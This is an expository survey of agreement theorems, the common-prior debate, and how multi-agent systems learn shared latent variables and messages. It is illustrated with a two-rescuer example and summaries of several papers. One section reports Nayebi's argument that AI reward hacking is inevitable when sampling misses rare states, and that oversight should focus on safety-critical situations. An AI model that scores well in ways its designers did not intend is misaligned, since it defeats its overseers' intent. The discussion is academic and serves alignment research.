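Alice's information divides the set into groups of situations she cannot tell apart. If her probability for the event is common knowledge, it is the same in every group. The event's probability over the whole set is an average over these groups, so it equals Alice's probability. By the same argument, it equals Bob's. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability over the set, so Alice and Bob must agree.

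In the card example, the event has probability 1/2 over the whole set. Alice's probability is 1/2 in both groups. Bob's is 1/3 in the group of three cards and 1 in the group with only the 4. Weighted by group size, Bob's probabilities average to 1/2, but because they differ, his probability is not common knowledge.

### Talking until opinions match

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) considers two agents with a common prior who repeatedly announce their probabilities for an event and revise them. If each agent's information can take only finitely many values, their probabilities become equal after finitely many steps.

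In the card example, Alice first announces 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because Alice would say 1/2 whatever the card. Bob announces 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the card is not 4. Alice already knew this and says 1/2 again. Bob can now rule out 3, because if the card were 3, Alice would have worked that out and said 0. He moves to 1/2, and they agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that agents can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of steps before they suddenly agree.

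One exchange may not be enough to reach agreement, because a probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. One gets three heads and a tail, and the other gets three tails and a head. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as if the first had tossed a single head and the second a single tail. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, neither knows how much weight to give the other's probability, and they may have to revise their probabilities several times before they agree.

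In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proves a limit on how many messages such a conversation needs. The agents can bring their probabilities within ε of each other, except with probability at most δ under their common prior, by exchanging at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much either of them knows. Agreeing within 0.1 in 90% of cases therefore takes at most 1,000 messages, and agreeing within 0.25 in 75% of cases takes at most 64.

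The proof tracks the average square of an agent's probability over all possible outcomes. Alice's probability equals the average of the probabilities Bob might hold after hearing it. The average square of a set of numbers exceeds the square of their average by their average squared distance from it, so Bob's average square exceeds Alice's by the average squared difference between their probabilities. For example, a rescuer with one signal believes "left" with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the average square is 0.34. A colleague who hears this belief and has a separate signal moves to 0.941, 0.5 or 0.059, and the average square rises to 0.382. As long as the agents disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) messages.

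Agents can avoid sending exact probabilities, which could have endless decimal places, by saying only whether their probability is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary listener who hears the conversation but has no private information. Each message then takes two bits, and the number of messages is still of order 1/ε² for a fixed δ, whatever the size of the state space. By contrast, agents computing a typical function of their combined data to a fixed accuracy must exchange about as many bits as each of them holds. Aaronson's agents need fewer because they only have to agree with each other, whether or not they are right.

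Announcing probabilities is not always the quickest way to agree. In one of Aaronson's examples it takes almost 1/ε² messages, but the agents can achieve the same result by each sending one deliberately noisy message, using a number of bits that does not depend on ε. The best lower bound Aaronson proves for all methods is only of order log(1/ε) bits.

Human conversations rarely resemble these exchanges, and few people go into an argument with the expectations that a shared prior requires. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows.

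### Equal opinions that are not pooled

Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of their own fair coin toss, and the question is whether the results differ. The tosses are independent, so each assigns probability 1/2 whatever they see. Their opinions are therefore equal and common knowledge from the start, and announcing them reveals nothing. If they showed each other the coins, they would know the answer, so the belief based on their pooled information is always 0 or 1.

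In terms of Aaronson's proof, the average square stays at 0.25, whereas the pooled belief would raise it to 0.5. The bound limits how long the average square can rise, but not how high.

Dietrich's formula also gives 1/2 here, because whether the coins differ is not a shared latent cause of what the agents see. If the coins differ, Alice's coin determines Bob's. In the rescue, the door is a shared latent cause, so rescuers who know the prior reach the pooled belief after one exchange.

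Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that cases like the two coins are rare. With probability 1, the first exchange leads to the opinion the agents would have reached by sharing all their information. For example, if Bob's coin instead lands heads with probability 0.51, Alice's probability that the coins differ is 0.49 after seeing heads and 0.51 after seeing tails. Bob can work out Alice's coin from that number and then knows whether the coins differ. This requires exact announcements, because if Alice rounded to one decimal place, Bob would hear 0.5 either way.

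### Agreeing on what to do

Teams often need to agree only on an action. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which Alice and Bob have private observations and exchange messages. Charlie, who has no private information, then acts for the team based on those messages.

Suppose Alice and Bob each see their own row of five fair coins. The team scores 1 if Charlie correctly says, for all five positions, whether Alice's coin matches Bob's, and 0 otherwise. All 32 possible answers look equally good to both Alice and Bob. Neither has any reason to object to the other's proposed answer, so they can agree at once, but they score 1/32 on average. If they sent Charlie ten bits, one for each coin, they would always score 1.

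Bedaywi and colleagues prove that such gaps arise in general. If a team needs c bits to make the best decisions, there are games in which the agents agree immediately on the best action but score no more than 2^(−c/2), which is 1/32 when c is 10.

Agreement on an action can also be temporary, because further messages may change the agents' minds. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore define lasting agreement, in which the agreed action never changes again. It guarantees a score of at least 2^(−c/2), but this guarantee is no better than 1/32 in the game with five coins each. In some games where a few bits would be enough, reaching lasting agreement also takes a number of steps proportional to the number of observations an agent could have made. An agent with 1,024 possible observations could instead send its observation in ten bits.

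They propose searching directly for a short and useful protocol. If some conversation of c bits achieves a certain score, their algorithm finds a protocol that scores within ε of it, in time polynomial in the size of the game. The algorithm groups observations that agents could not usefully distinguish through any short conversation. The number of bits in the resulting protocol grows exponentially with c but doesn't depend on the number of possible observations or actions. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method that always leads to perfect decisions can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

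Bedaywi and colleagues note that earlier researchers found conditions under which agreement does lead to good decisions. One of these results requires the state to be a shared latent cause of the agents' signals, but the answer in the five-coin game is not a cause of the signals in this sense.

### When the priors differ

Aumann's proof needs the event to have a single probability over the set of situations. Without a common prior, Alice and Bob can assign it different probabilities. For example, the two rescuers disagreed about the relay's accuracy, so they held beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6 after the same signal. If each knows the other's model, each can predict the other's belief exactly, so announcing their beliefs changes neither. They can disagree openly forever without either making an error of reasoning.

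Researchers dispute how realistic the common prior is. Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann pointed out that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. But this evidence is not conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

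The economist Stephen Morris made the objection more forcefully in 1995. If people had common priors, they could never publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people often do. Aaronson replies by asking what made their priors differ. Whatever the first influence was, such as a friend or a teacher, the two people must have had the same prior before it, so their later differences would come from the different information their experiences gave them. If the difference goes back to their genes, it is hard to see why anyone should trust their own prior more than someone else's.

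Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, answers Morris in another way. Aumann's proof also assumes it is common knowledge which prior the agents share, that they update it by conditioning, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Weakening any one of these assumptions allows people with a common prior to disagree openly, so public disagreement does not prove that priors differ. Lederman adds that the usual argument for common priors supports only the claim that rational people share a prior, not that they know which one it is.

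In a variant of the rescue, both rescuers start at 0.5, but only rescuer 1 receives a signal, which points left. Rescuer 1 announces 0.8. Rescuer 2 thinks rescuer 1 is equally likely to have received a signal or to have always favoured the left door for no good reason, and so moves only to 0.65. Rescuer 1 learns nothing from this number and stays at 0.8, and further announcements change nothing. They still disagree because rescuer 2 did not know that they started with the same prior.

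A team that plans together in a Dec-POMDP meets these conditions by design if the model and joint policy are common knowledge. The objections are more serious for people and for agents that different developers trained separately.

### Nayebi's framework for people and AI systems

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses agreement theory to study how much communication it takes to align AI systems with people. Earlier frameworks such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning implicitly assume a common prior, but the later version of the paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), does not.

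In Nayebi's model, N agents, some of them human, discuss M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective has up to D states and gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The agents broadcast their expected scores and update on what they hear. They succeed if, for every objective, the expected scores of every pair of agents end up within ε of each other with high probability. The prior distance ν measures how far apart two agents start. If each agent has a single prior, ν is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities over all states. For the rescuers who disagree about the relay, the four states combine the door with whether the relay is working. Their probabilities differ by 0.1 in each state, so ν is 0.4.

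Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the number of bits that agents must exchange in the worst case.

| Kind of protocol | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any protocol | M N² log(1/ε) |
| The agents' beliefs end up closer together than their priors were | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Each bit changes the odds by a limited factor, and the agents first establish a common prior | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

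Doubling the number of objectives doubles these bounds, and doubling the number of agents quadruples them. The agents share a common prior in the example used to prove the bound for all protocols, so more agents and objectives can require more communication even when priors don't differ. The last bound also grows with the number of states, unlike the number of messages in Aaronson's result. If a state has 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible states. With ν at 0.4, Dν is then more than 400 million, whereas log(1/ε) is less than 7 for an ε of 0.01.

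Nayebi also gives an algorithm in which, for each objective, the agents exchange messages until their beliefs could all have come from one prior, then continue as in Aaronson's method. This takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages in total. The argument assumes that whenever agents disagree, some message will surprise one of them and rule out some states. But the rescuers who disagree about the relay never surprise each other if their priors are common knowledge, so they would need new evidence, such as an open door, to reach agreement.

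Agents with limited computing power do much worse. Nayebi considers a procedure where such agents estimate one another's opinions by sampling and must be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose requirements, the bound on the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one procedure, so it doesn't show that all procedures are this slow. Nayebi also proves that if priors differ only over very rare states, any procedure of this sampling type can need an enormous number of samples to detect the difference.

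Nayebi concludes from these results that nobody can efficiently align AI systems with "all human values", and that developers should seek consensus on a small set of objectives. Nayebi also argues that because sampling misses rare states, there will inevitably be some reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend. The paper therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

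The case against long lists of objectives is strongest when the number of objectives grows as fast as the number of states. For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 0.01, the lower bound for any protocol is about 66 million bits, ignoring the constant factor. In a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of the work, one participant argues that training a model on text cannot avoid the bound, because it applies wherever the bits come from. Another answers that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, since 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits. The bounds also concern only agreement. People and AI systems could agree on an expected score while their combined information implied a different one, as with the two coins.

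### Agreement without a shared cause

Aumann's theorem assumes one probability distribution over everything the agents might observe. Players who measure entangled particles, or who share an imaginary PR box, may have no such distribution over the results of all their possible measurements. *Observers of quantum systems cannot agree to disagree* (Contreras-Tejada, Scarpa and colleagues, 2021) investigates whether these players can disagree openly. It replaces common knowledge with common certainty, which means that each player assigns probability 1 to the other's opinion, to the other being certain of the first player's opinion, and so on.

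A PR box can produce such a disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob each enter 0 or 1, and their output bits always match unless Alice enters 1 and Bob enters 0, in which case they differ. Both enter 0 and receive 0. They then consider which bit they would have received if both had entered 1. This looks like a single question because their bits would have matched.

Alice is certain that the answer is 0, because if Bob had entered 1, his bit would have matched the 0 that she received. Bob is certain that the answer is 1, because if Alice had entered 1, her bit would have differed from the 0 that he received. Each is also certain of the other's opinion, because their bits always match when both enter 0. Their opinions are as far apart as possible, and this is common certainty.

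Contreras-Tejada and colleagues prove that observers of quantum systems can never agree to disagree, however many measurements and results there are. They suggest that this impossibility might be a physical principle that any theory of the world should satisfy.

Aumann's theorem applies if a shared cause fixed in advance explains the results. Agreement does not require such a cause, since quantum players cannot agree to disagree even when no such cause explains their results. But preventing the players from signalling through the device is not enough to guarantee agreement, since the PR box also prevents signalling.

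The disagreement over the PR box concerns only bits that nobody received. Agents in a Dec-POMDP that describes a PR box still share one distribution over the events that actually occur. If the model and the joint policy are common knowledge, the agents therefore cannot agree to disagree about those events.

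## Learning a shared latent variable from separate observations

The pooling formula and the agreement theorems concern agents who already know how their observations depend on the hidden state. When agents have to learn this from experience, several models may fit their observations equally well but lead to different beliefs about the hidden state. Two agents may also learn the same hidden variable but label its values differently, so that each misreads the other's messages.

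### What the signals alone reveal

Suppose a control room records both rescuers' signals on thousands of nights but never learns which door hid the victim. The signals match on 68% of nights, which fits two signals that are each correct with probability 0.8. It also fits a first signal that is correct with probability 0.68 and a second that is always correct. The two models give every pair of signals the same probability but lead to different beliefs about which door hid the victim.

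| Signals (rescuer 1, rescuer 2) | Probability in both models | Pooled belief in "left", accuracies 0.8 and 0.8 | Pooled belief in "left", accuracies 0.68 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.34 | 0.941 | 1 |
| left, right | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0 |
| right, left | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1 |
| right, right | 0.34 | 0.059 | 0 |

A planner who sees both signals can average at most 6 points under the first model, but averages 10 under the second by always following rescuer 2. More nights of data cannot show which model is right, because both make the same predictions about everything the control room records.

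Many other models fit too. If the doors are equally likely and each signal is as accurate for one door as for the other, signals with accuracies c₁ and c₂ match with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2c_1 - 1)(2c_2 - 1)$$

The record therefore determines only the product (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1), which is 0.36. If both signals are better than chance, each accuracy could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1, and the pooled belief after two left signals could be anywhere from 0.941 to 1.

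A third rescuer with an independent signal settles the accuracies. Let mᵢⱼ be the product for rescuers i and j, which is twice their match rate minus 1. Three pairs give three products, and

$$(2c_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

If the third signal is correct with probability 0.7 and the other two with probability 0.8, it matches each of them on 62% of nights. The pairwise products (2cᵢ − 1)(2cⱼ − 1) are then 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, so 2c₁ − 1 is 0.6 and c₁ is 0.8. If the first two signals instead had accuracies of 0.68 and 1, the third would match the first on 57% of nights and the second on 70%.

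The square root could also be −0.6, which gives accuracies of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. This is the same model with the names of the doors swapped, and signals alone can't rule it out. To choose between the two versions, the control room has to assume that signals are right more often than wrong, or watch a few doors being opened. If three rescuers each worked through the record alone, calling the hidden values "state 1" and "state 2", they could all find the right model and still mean different doors by "state 1".

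The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent given the door. Suppose the first two come over the single relay while the third has its own channel. The relayed signals always match, and the third still matches each of them on 62% of nights. The formula then gives the relayed signals an accuracy of 1 and the third an accuracy of 0.62 instead of its true 0.7. This model fits the record perfectly, but its hidden variable is the relay's message rather than the door. A fourth signal with its own channel and an accuracy of 0.7 would reveal the mistake, because it would match the third on 58% of nights, whereas the model predicts 53%.

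### When one agent's hidden variable translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that its hidden variable corresponds to something in another agent's model. Alice and Bob each learn a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and their models give these observations the same probabilities. Each model has its own hidden variable, and the two observations are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation, and it defines a shared latent cause. Alice wants her variable Λ to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his variable could work out the value of hers.

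They prove that she has this guarantee exactly when Λ also satisfies redundancy, which means that each observation alone determines it:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known.

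Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable must determine anything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable. X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so this choice satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee must cover this choice, so X₁ alone must determine Λ. The same argument applies to X₂.

The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within ε₁ bits, and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely. Unless the bias is close to one half, either batch is nearly always enough to tell whether heads or tails is more common overall. The second batch leaves 0.058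 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the first, so the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

The door is not a natural latent for the two rescuers. One signal with accuracy 0.8 leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the door, so the bound is 1.44 bits. This guarantees nothing, because the door carries only 1 bit. Translation can fail, as it does with the control room's second model. The hidden variable in that model always equals rescuer 2's signal, which does not determine the door in the first model.

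This would change if each rescuer received 25 independent signals about the same door. The majority of a rescuer's signals would then be wrong less than once in 2,500 nights. One batch would leave about 0.002 bits of uncertainty about the door, and the bound would fall to about 0.003 bits. In any other model that made the two batches independent, the hidden variable would have to contain almost all the information about the door, even if it also recorded much else.

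Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if the two observations are independent given some quantity that either one alone determines. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and on the probabilities of both. When the theorem applies, it shows that a translation exists but does not supply it. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables, and two agents with perfect natural latents could use opposite names for the doors.

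### Separating shared variables from private ones

Agents in a team often share some hidden variables but not others. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, study this case in teams of language models. Their data are the models' internal states, the lists of numbers each model has computed just before the agents communicate. They assume that H = f(Z), where H is the states of all the agents together, Z is a list of hidden variables, which they call thoughts, and f is an unknown function. In their example, two agents advise on how to reach an airport. One agent's answer depends on luggage and speed and the other's on speed and punctuality, so only speed is shared.

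Zheng and colleagues prove that if a learned model reproduces the distribution of H with as few links as possible between hidden variables and states, then for any pair of agents it does not mix their shared variables with their private ones. The model also correctly recovers which agents depend on which variables, up to relabelling. The theorems separate only groups of variables, so two concerns that both agents share could still be mixed with each other.

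The proof assumes that f is smooth and invertible, and that its behaviour varies enough across the data to reveal every link. Invertibility is a strong condition because it means that the agents' combined states determine every hidden variable. The theorem does not cover the rescuers, because their two signals do not determine the door. It applies to hidden variables that the data contain in scrambled form, and the control room's data do not contain the answer.

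Zheng and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on all the agents' states together, with a penalty on the number of links. Before its next answer, each agent receives the recovered variables that relate to its own state as extra input. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the method recovered the shared and private parts, while the same network without the penalty mixed them. They also tested the method on mathematics problems, with three agents debating for two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the MATH benchmark for three of their five models.

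| Model | One agent alone | Debate after fine-tuning the models | Debate with recovered variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-1.7B | 43.6 | 75.8 | 93.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.8 | 60.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | 36.2 | 39.7 | 45.6 |

The method scored highest for all five models on MATH and for four of the five on GSM8K, which has easier problems. These scores do not show that the recovered variables are the ones that drive the agents' answers, since nobody knows the true variables for a language model. The method also needs access to every agent's internal states in one place, which the developers of closed models do not provide.

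### Training on recordings of the true state

If the true state is available during training, the agents don't have to agree on names for the states, because each learns to predict the same labelled variable. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give each agent a network that turns its private history into a probability distribution over states. The networks train on recordings of the agents acting at random, labelled with the true state from the simulator. The agents then learn from reward without seeing the true state or communicating.

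Pritz and Leung compared this method with two others that have memory but learn only from reward, on four small grid tasks with three training runs each. Their method finished with the highest scores on three of the tasks. All the methods did poorly on the fourth, in which ten agents can move to any of six reward fields and earn a bonus for arriving together. Only two agents know which two fields give higher rewards, and the other eight would have to infer this from those two agents' movements.

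Pritz and Leung attribute their method's failure to its training data. The agents moved at random, so their movements revealed nothing about what they knew, and the networks learned to ignore those movements. In effect, each network learned what Hu and colleagues call a grounded belief, which treats teammates' actions as uninformative. Training on recordings of the true state keeps agents from using different names for the same state, but the learned belief still depends on the policies the agents followed when the data were recorded.

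In another task, one of three boxes holds a treasure, and visiting an "oracle" reveals which. Before the visit, the average of the learned belief lies near the midpoint of the three boxes, where there is no box, but the belief's wide spread shows that the network is uncertain. A network that output only its single best estimate would give the midpoint with no sign of this uncertainty.

*GlobeDiff* addresses this problem with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into one plausible global state, much as DIMA does. An extra random variable z lets the same observation lead to several states. During training, one network chooses z with access to the true state, and another learns to predict that choice from the observations alone. Only the second network is used when the team acts. Repeated draws would then give one box or another, but never the midpoint.

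If the learned distribution is at a distance W from the correct one, the expected squared error of a draw is at most 2W² + 4Var(s | x), where Var(s | x) is the variance of the true state s given the observations x. The second term remains even for a perfect model, because the observations leave the state uncertain. For example, a rescuer who assigns probability 0.8 to one of two doors and draws a door from that belief will choose wrongly with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, whereas entering the more probable door is wrong with probability 0.2. Agents in *GlobeDiff* act on one draw, so they can also lose information about their own uncertainty.

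The experiments use versions of the SMAC combat tasks that hide the enemies' types and health, because the original observations reveal so much that agents do not need to infer the state. In one set of tasks, each agent infers the state from its own recent history, and in the other, the agents share their current observations first. The method won more battles than three competing approaches on most maps, with three training runs per result. With simpler networks in place of the diffusion model, agents did little better than those that did not infer the state. When agents fed the shared observations directly into their policies, they sometimes did worse than agents that shared nothing.

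### Messages as the shared variable

Collective predictive coding treats the agents' messages as a hidden variable that explains everyone's observations. The agents learn to send messages that explain those observations well, without using the true state. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version called MARL-CPC that each agent can train separately.

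They start from a model of the whole group. Let xᵢ be agent i's observation, mᵢ its message and m the list of all the messages. The model is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_N, m) = P(m) \prod_i P_i(x_i \mid m)$$

so the messages together act as a shared latent cause. Computing the exact distribution of m would take everyone's observations. Each agent therefore uses a network Qᵢ(mᵢ | xᵢ) that chooses its own message from its own observation. A standard inequality then gives a lower bound on the log probability of the group's observations, and the bound splits into one term per agent:

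$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_i(x_i \mid m)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_i(m_i \mid x_i)\,\|\,P(m_i)\big)$$

The first part is larger when agent i can reconstruct its own observation from everyone's messages. The second part penalises message choices that depart from a fixed prior, which is uniform in the experiments. Each agent adjusts only its own networks and treats the messages it receives as fixed. The agent's policy also takes the messages as input and learns from reward, but the reward does not affect which messages the agents send.

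This objective does not always favour useful messages. Suppose an agent observes a fair coin flip and can send one of two messages. If the message reveals the result, the reconstruction term is 0 and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If the message is random, the reconstruction term is −0.69 and the penalty is 0. The total is −0.69 either way. If the designer shrinks the penalty, the revealing message scores higher. The objective also does not require two agents to use the same message for the same thing, so a receiver must learn from reward what each sender's messages mean.

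Yoshida and Taniguchi first tested MARL-CPC on a choice between left and right in which only one of two agents sees the correct answer. Each agent earns 1 for its own correct choice and loses 0.1 for a wrong one, so the informed agent gains nothing by helping. Without communication, the pair can average at most 1.45. Agents that used MARL-CPC came close to the maximum of 2. Agents that treated messages as ordinary actions and learned them from reward did no better than agents that could not communicate.

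In a second task, called Observer, a stationary agent sees where a reward lies on a 4 × 4 grid but earns nothing, while another agent searches for it. MARL-CPC again beat both alternatives, and its performance dropped sharply when random messages replaced the trained ones. When Yoshida and Taniguchi changed the left-or-right task so that the agents earned the reward only if both were correct, messages learned from reward also worked, though more slowly and less well. Agents in a Dec-POMDP also share a reward, so the advantage of collective predictive coding is probably smaller there than in games where agents have separate rewards.

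MARL-CPC's messages depend only on the current observation. In *Dreamer-CPC*, each agent's messages come from the latent state of its own world model, which summarises the agent's history. The objective adds the message terms to the usual world-model terms for predicting observations and rewards. The message penalty has a weight of 0.001 or less, so it discourages informative messages only slightly.

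The tests used Observer and a new task called CatchApple. In CatchApple, one agent watches an object fall and another must move to catch it without seeing where it will land. The object disappears from view in one row, so the two agents' current observations, even combined, do not always reveal its position. The table gives the typical return over ten training runs.

| Method | Observer | CatchApple |
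|---|---|---|
| World-model agents that share all observations | 53.63 | 38.21 |
| *Dreamer-CPC*, four messages with 5 values each | 39.85 | 28.53 |
| *Dreamer-CPC*, one message with 20 values | 19.72 | 20.47 |
| Yoshida and Taniguchi's method, four messages with 5 values each | 6.81 | 5.52 |
| World-model agents that do not communicate | 0.48 | 5.93 |

World-model agents did badly without messages, so communication explains most of the gain over that baseline. The earlier method differs in both its messages and how its agents learn to act, so the comparison with it does not separate the two effects. Four messages allow 625 combinations and one message allows only 20, which may explain why four did better, although 20 is enough to cover the 16 possible reward locations in Observer. The study did not analyse what the messages contained, and both tasks involve only two agents.

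### Agreeing on what the messages mean

Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, train two agents to use the same code. The agents share a single message that depends on both their internal states. The group's objective, the collective free energy, is the sum of each agent's prediction errors and penalties, plus a penalty on the shared message.

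Neither agent can see the other's internal state, so neither can compute the last penalty. Nomura and colleagues replace the shared message distribution with the product of two distributions, one per agent, and let each agent use the other's distribution as its prior. The penalty then measures how far apart the two agents' messages are. Agents exchange individual messages, not whole distributions, so the method estimates this gap with a contrastive loss, which trains each agent to make its message closer to the one its partner sends at the same moment than to the partner's other messages.

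The method was tested on two simulated agents that together steer a point along a star-shaped curve. Each agent sees one coordinate precisely and the other only in coarse steps, and each controls a different direction of movement. When both agents could see both coordinates precisely, communication made little difference. As the steps became coarser, a centralised model with access to both agents' internal states did best, agents with the common code came second, and agents that learned separately came last. The two agents' messages were nearly identical at each moment and followed the point's true path more closely than the centralised model's messages did. All the agents learned their movements by imitating an expert, and the results come from three training runs.

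Assuming a common code does not explain how a group settles on its words. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) starts with two agents who look at the same object from different angles. Their private impressions are correlated because they come from the same object, just as two left signals are 1.36 times as probable (0.34/0.25) for rescuers at the same building as for rescuers at unrelated ones. If the objects fall into categories, the category can serve as the shared variable that a word names. Taniguchi and colleagues note that private observations do not determine a single way to divide the world into categories. They also note that impressions may still be correlated within a category, which their simplified model ignores.

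The agents settle on words through a naming game. The speaker proposes a word with the probability that its own evidence gives that word. The listener accepts the word if it explains the listener's evidence better than the current word does. If it explains the evidence less well, the listener accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the proposed word's fit to the current word's fit.

Suppose the words are "left" and "right", the prior is even and both rescuers received the signal "left". Rescuer 1 proposes "right" 20% of the time, and rescuer 2 accepts a change from "left" to "right" with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The word changes from "left" to "right" with probability 0.05 per round, and back with probability 0.8. In the long run it is "left" for a fraction 0.8/0.85 = 0.941 of the time, which matches the pooled belief the rescuers would reach by sharing their signals, even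 though they exchange only words. This works only if they already mean the same door by "left" and know how accurate their signals are.

Taniguchi and colleagues also tested the game while the agents were still learning their categories. In one experiment, two agents named computer-rendered images of ten scanned objects, and each agent saw the objects from different camera angles. Over ten runs, agents playing the game agreed more on words and recovered the true categories better than agents whose listener accepted every proposal. A centralised method with access to both agents' data produced still more agreement on words, but the tests detected no difference between it and the game in how well the categories were recovered. The agents named different views of objects from their training set, so the experiment does not show that the words would carry over to new objects.

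### Watching the same outsider

Agents that cannot send messages can still hold similar beliefs if they observe the same thing. In *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues, 2026), every agent watches one outsider, the witness, that reacts to the whole team, such as prey whose movements depend on where all the hunters are. Every agent runs an identical network that estimates its teammates' positions from the witness's recent behaviour. The network trains on recordings of the true team state, as Pritz and Leung's belief models do, but when the team acts, each agent uses only what it sees.

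The agents' beliefs are nearly equal because they are based on nearly the same observations. Rescuers who depend on a single relay have the same advantage, so they never split up when they follow their signals.

Mehlman and colleagues compared the method with agents that choose for themselves which teammate or outsider to watch at each step, usually the one whose position they are least sure of. These agents estimate everything else from a model of how the team and the outsider behave. With either approach, an agent can watch only one other actor at a time. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which each method succeeded on five simulated tasks.

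| Task | All watch the witness | Each chooses whom to watch | Each sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding prey to a goal | 92.0 | 13.3 | 100.0 |
| Keeping a football from a defender | 36.8 | 0.0 | 67.3 |
| Shielding targets from a hostile drone | 74.7 | 9.8 | 99.1 |
| Containing a fire | 71.0 | 49.3 | 98.6 |
| Sharing a scarce resource among producers | 97.5 | 38.3 | 97.5 |

The agents that watch the witness use a trained network, whereas the others use a hand-built estimator, so the two groups differ in more than whom they watch. The estimator assumes that teammates follow the expert controller, but they actually follow policies trained to imitate it. If the expert is an imperfect stand-in for those policies, the gap in success rates overstates how much the common viewpoint alone contributes.

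Agents that watched the witness estimated the team more accurately and with less disagreement. Neither method distinguished well between the positions of individual teammates, but watching the witness gave better estimates of the team's centre. Mehlman and colleagues therefore described larger teams by a few summary numbers, such as their centre and shape. With 40 hunters or 60 producers, teams that watched the witness succeeded almost as often as teams whose members saw everything.

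The success rate was lowest in football, perhaps because the witness, the defender, reacts mainly to the ball and so reveals little about the players waiting for a pass. The witnesses in these tests followed fixed policies. If a witness changed its behaviour to mislead the team, all the agents would make the same mistake, and they could not detect it by comparing their beliefs, which would still agree.

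## Acting well when beliefs differ

Agents that watch the same outsider hold similar beliefs, but a team's reward depends on its actions. Equal beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for those actions to be coordinated.

### Equal beliefs, clashing actions

Suppose the two rescuers exchange signals that conflict. With an even prior, both now hold the pooled belief of 0.5, and entering either door together has an expected score of 0. If each rescuer tosses a separate coin to choose a door, they split up on half of these nights. Signals conflict on 32% of nights, so with a penalty of −20 for splitting up, the team's average falls from 6 to 2.8, even though the rescuers have shared everything they know.

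Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* by numbering all the joint actions beforehand. When two joint actions have the same expected reward, every robot takes the one with the higher number. No amount of evidence about the victim could replace this rule, because its purpose is to coordinate the team's choices.

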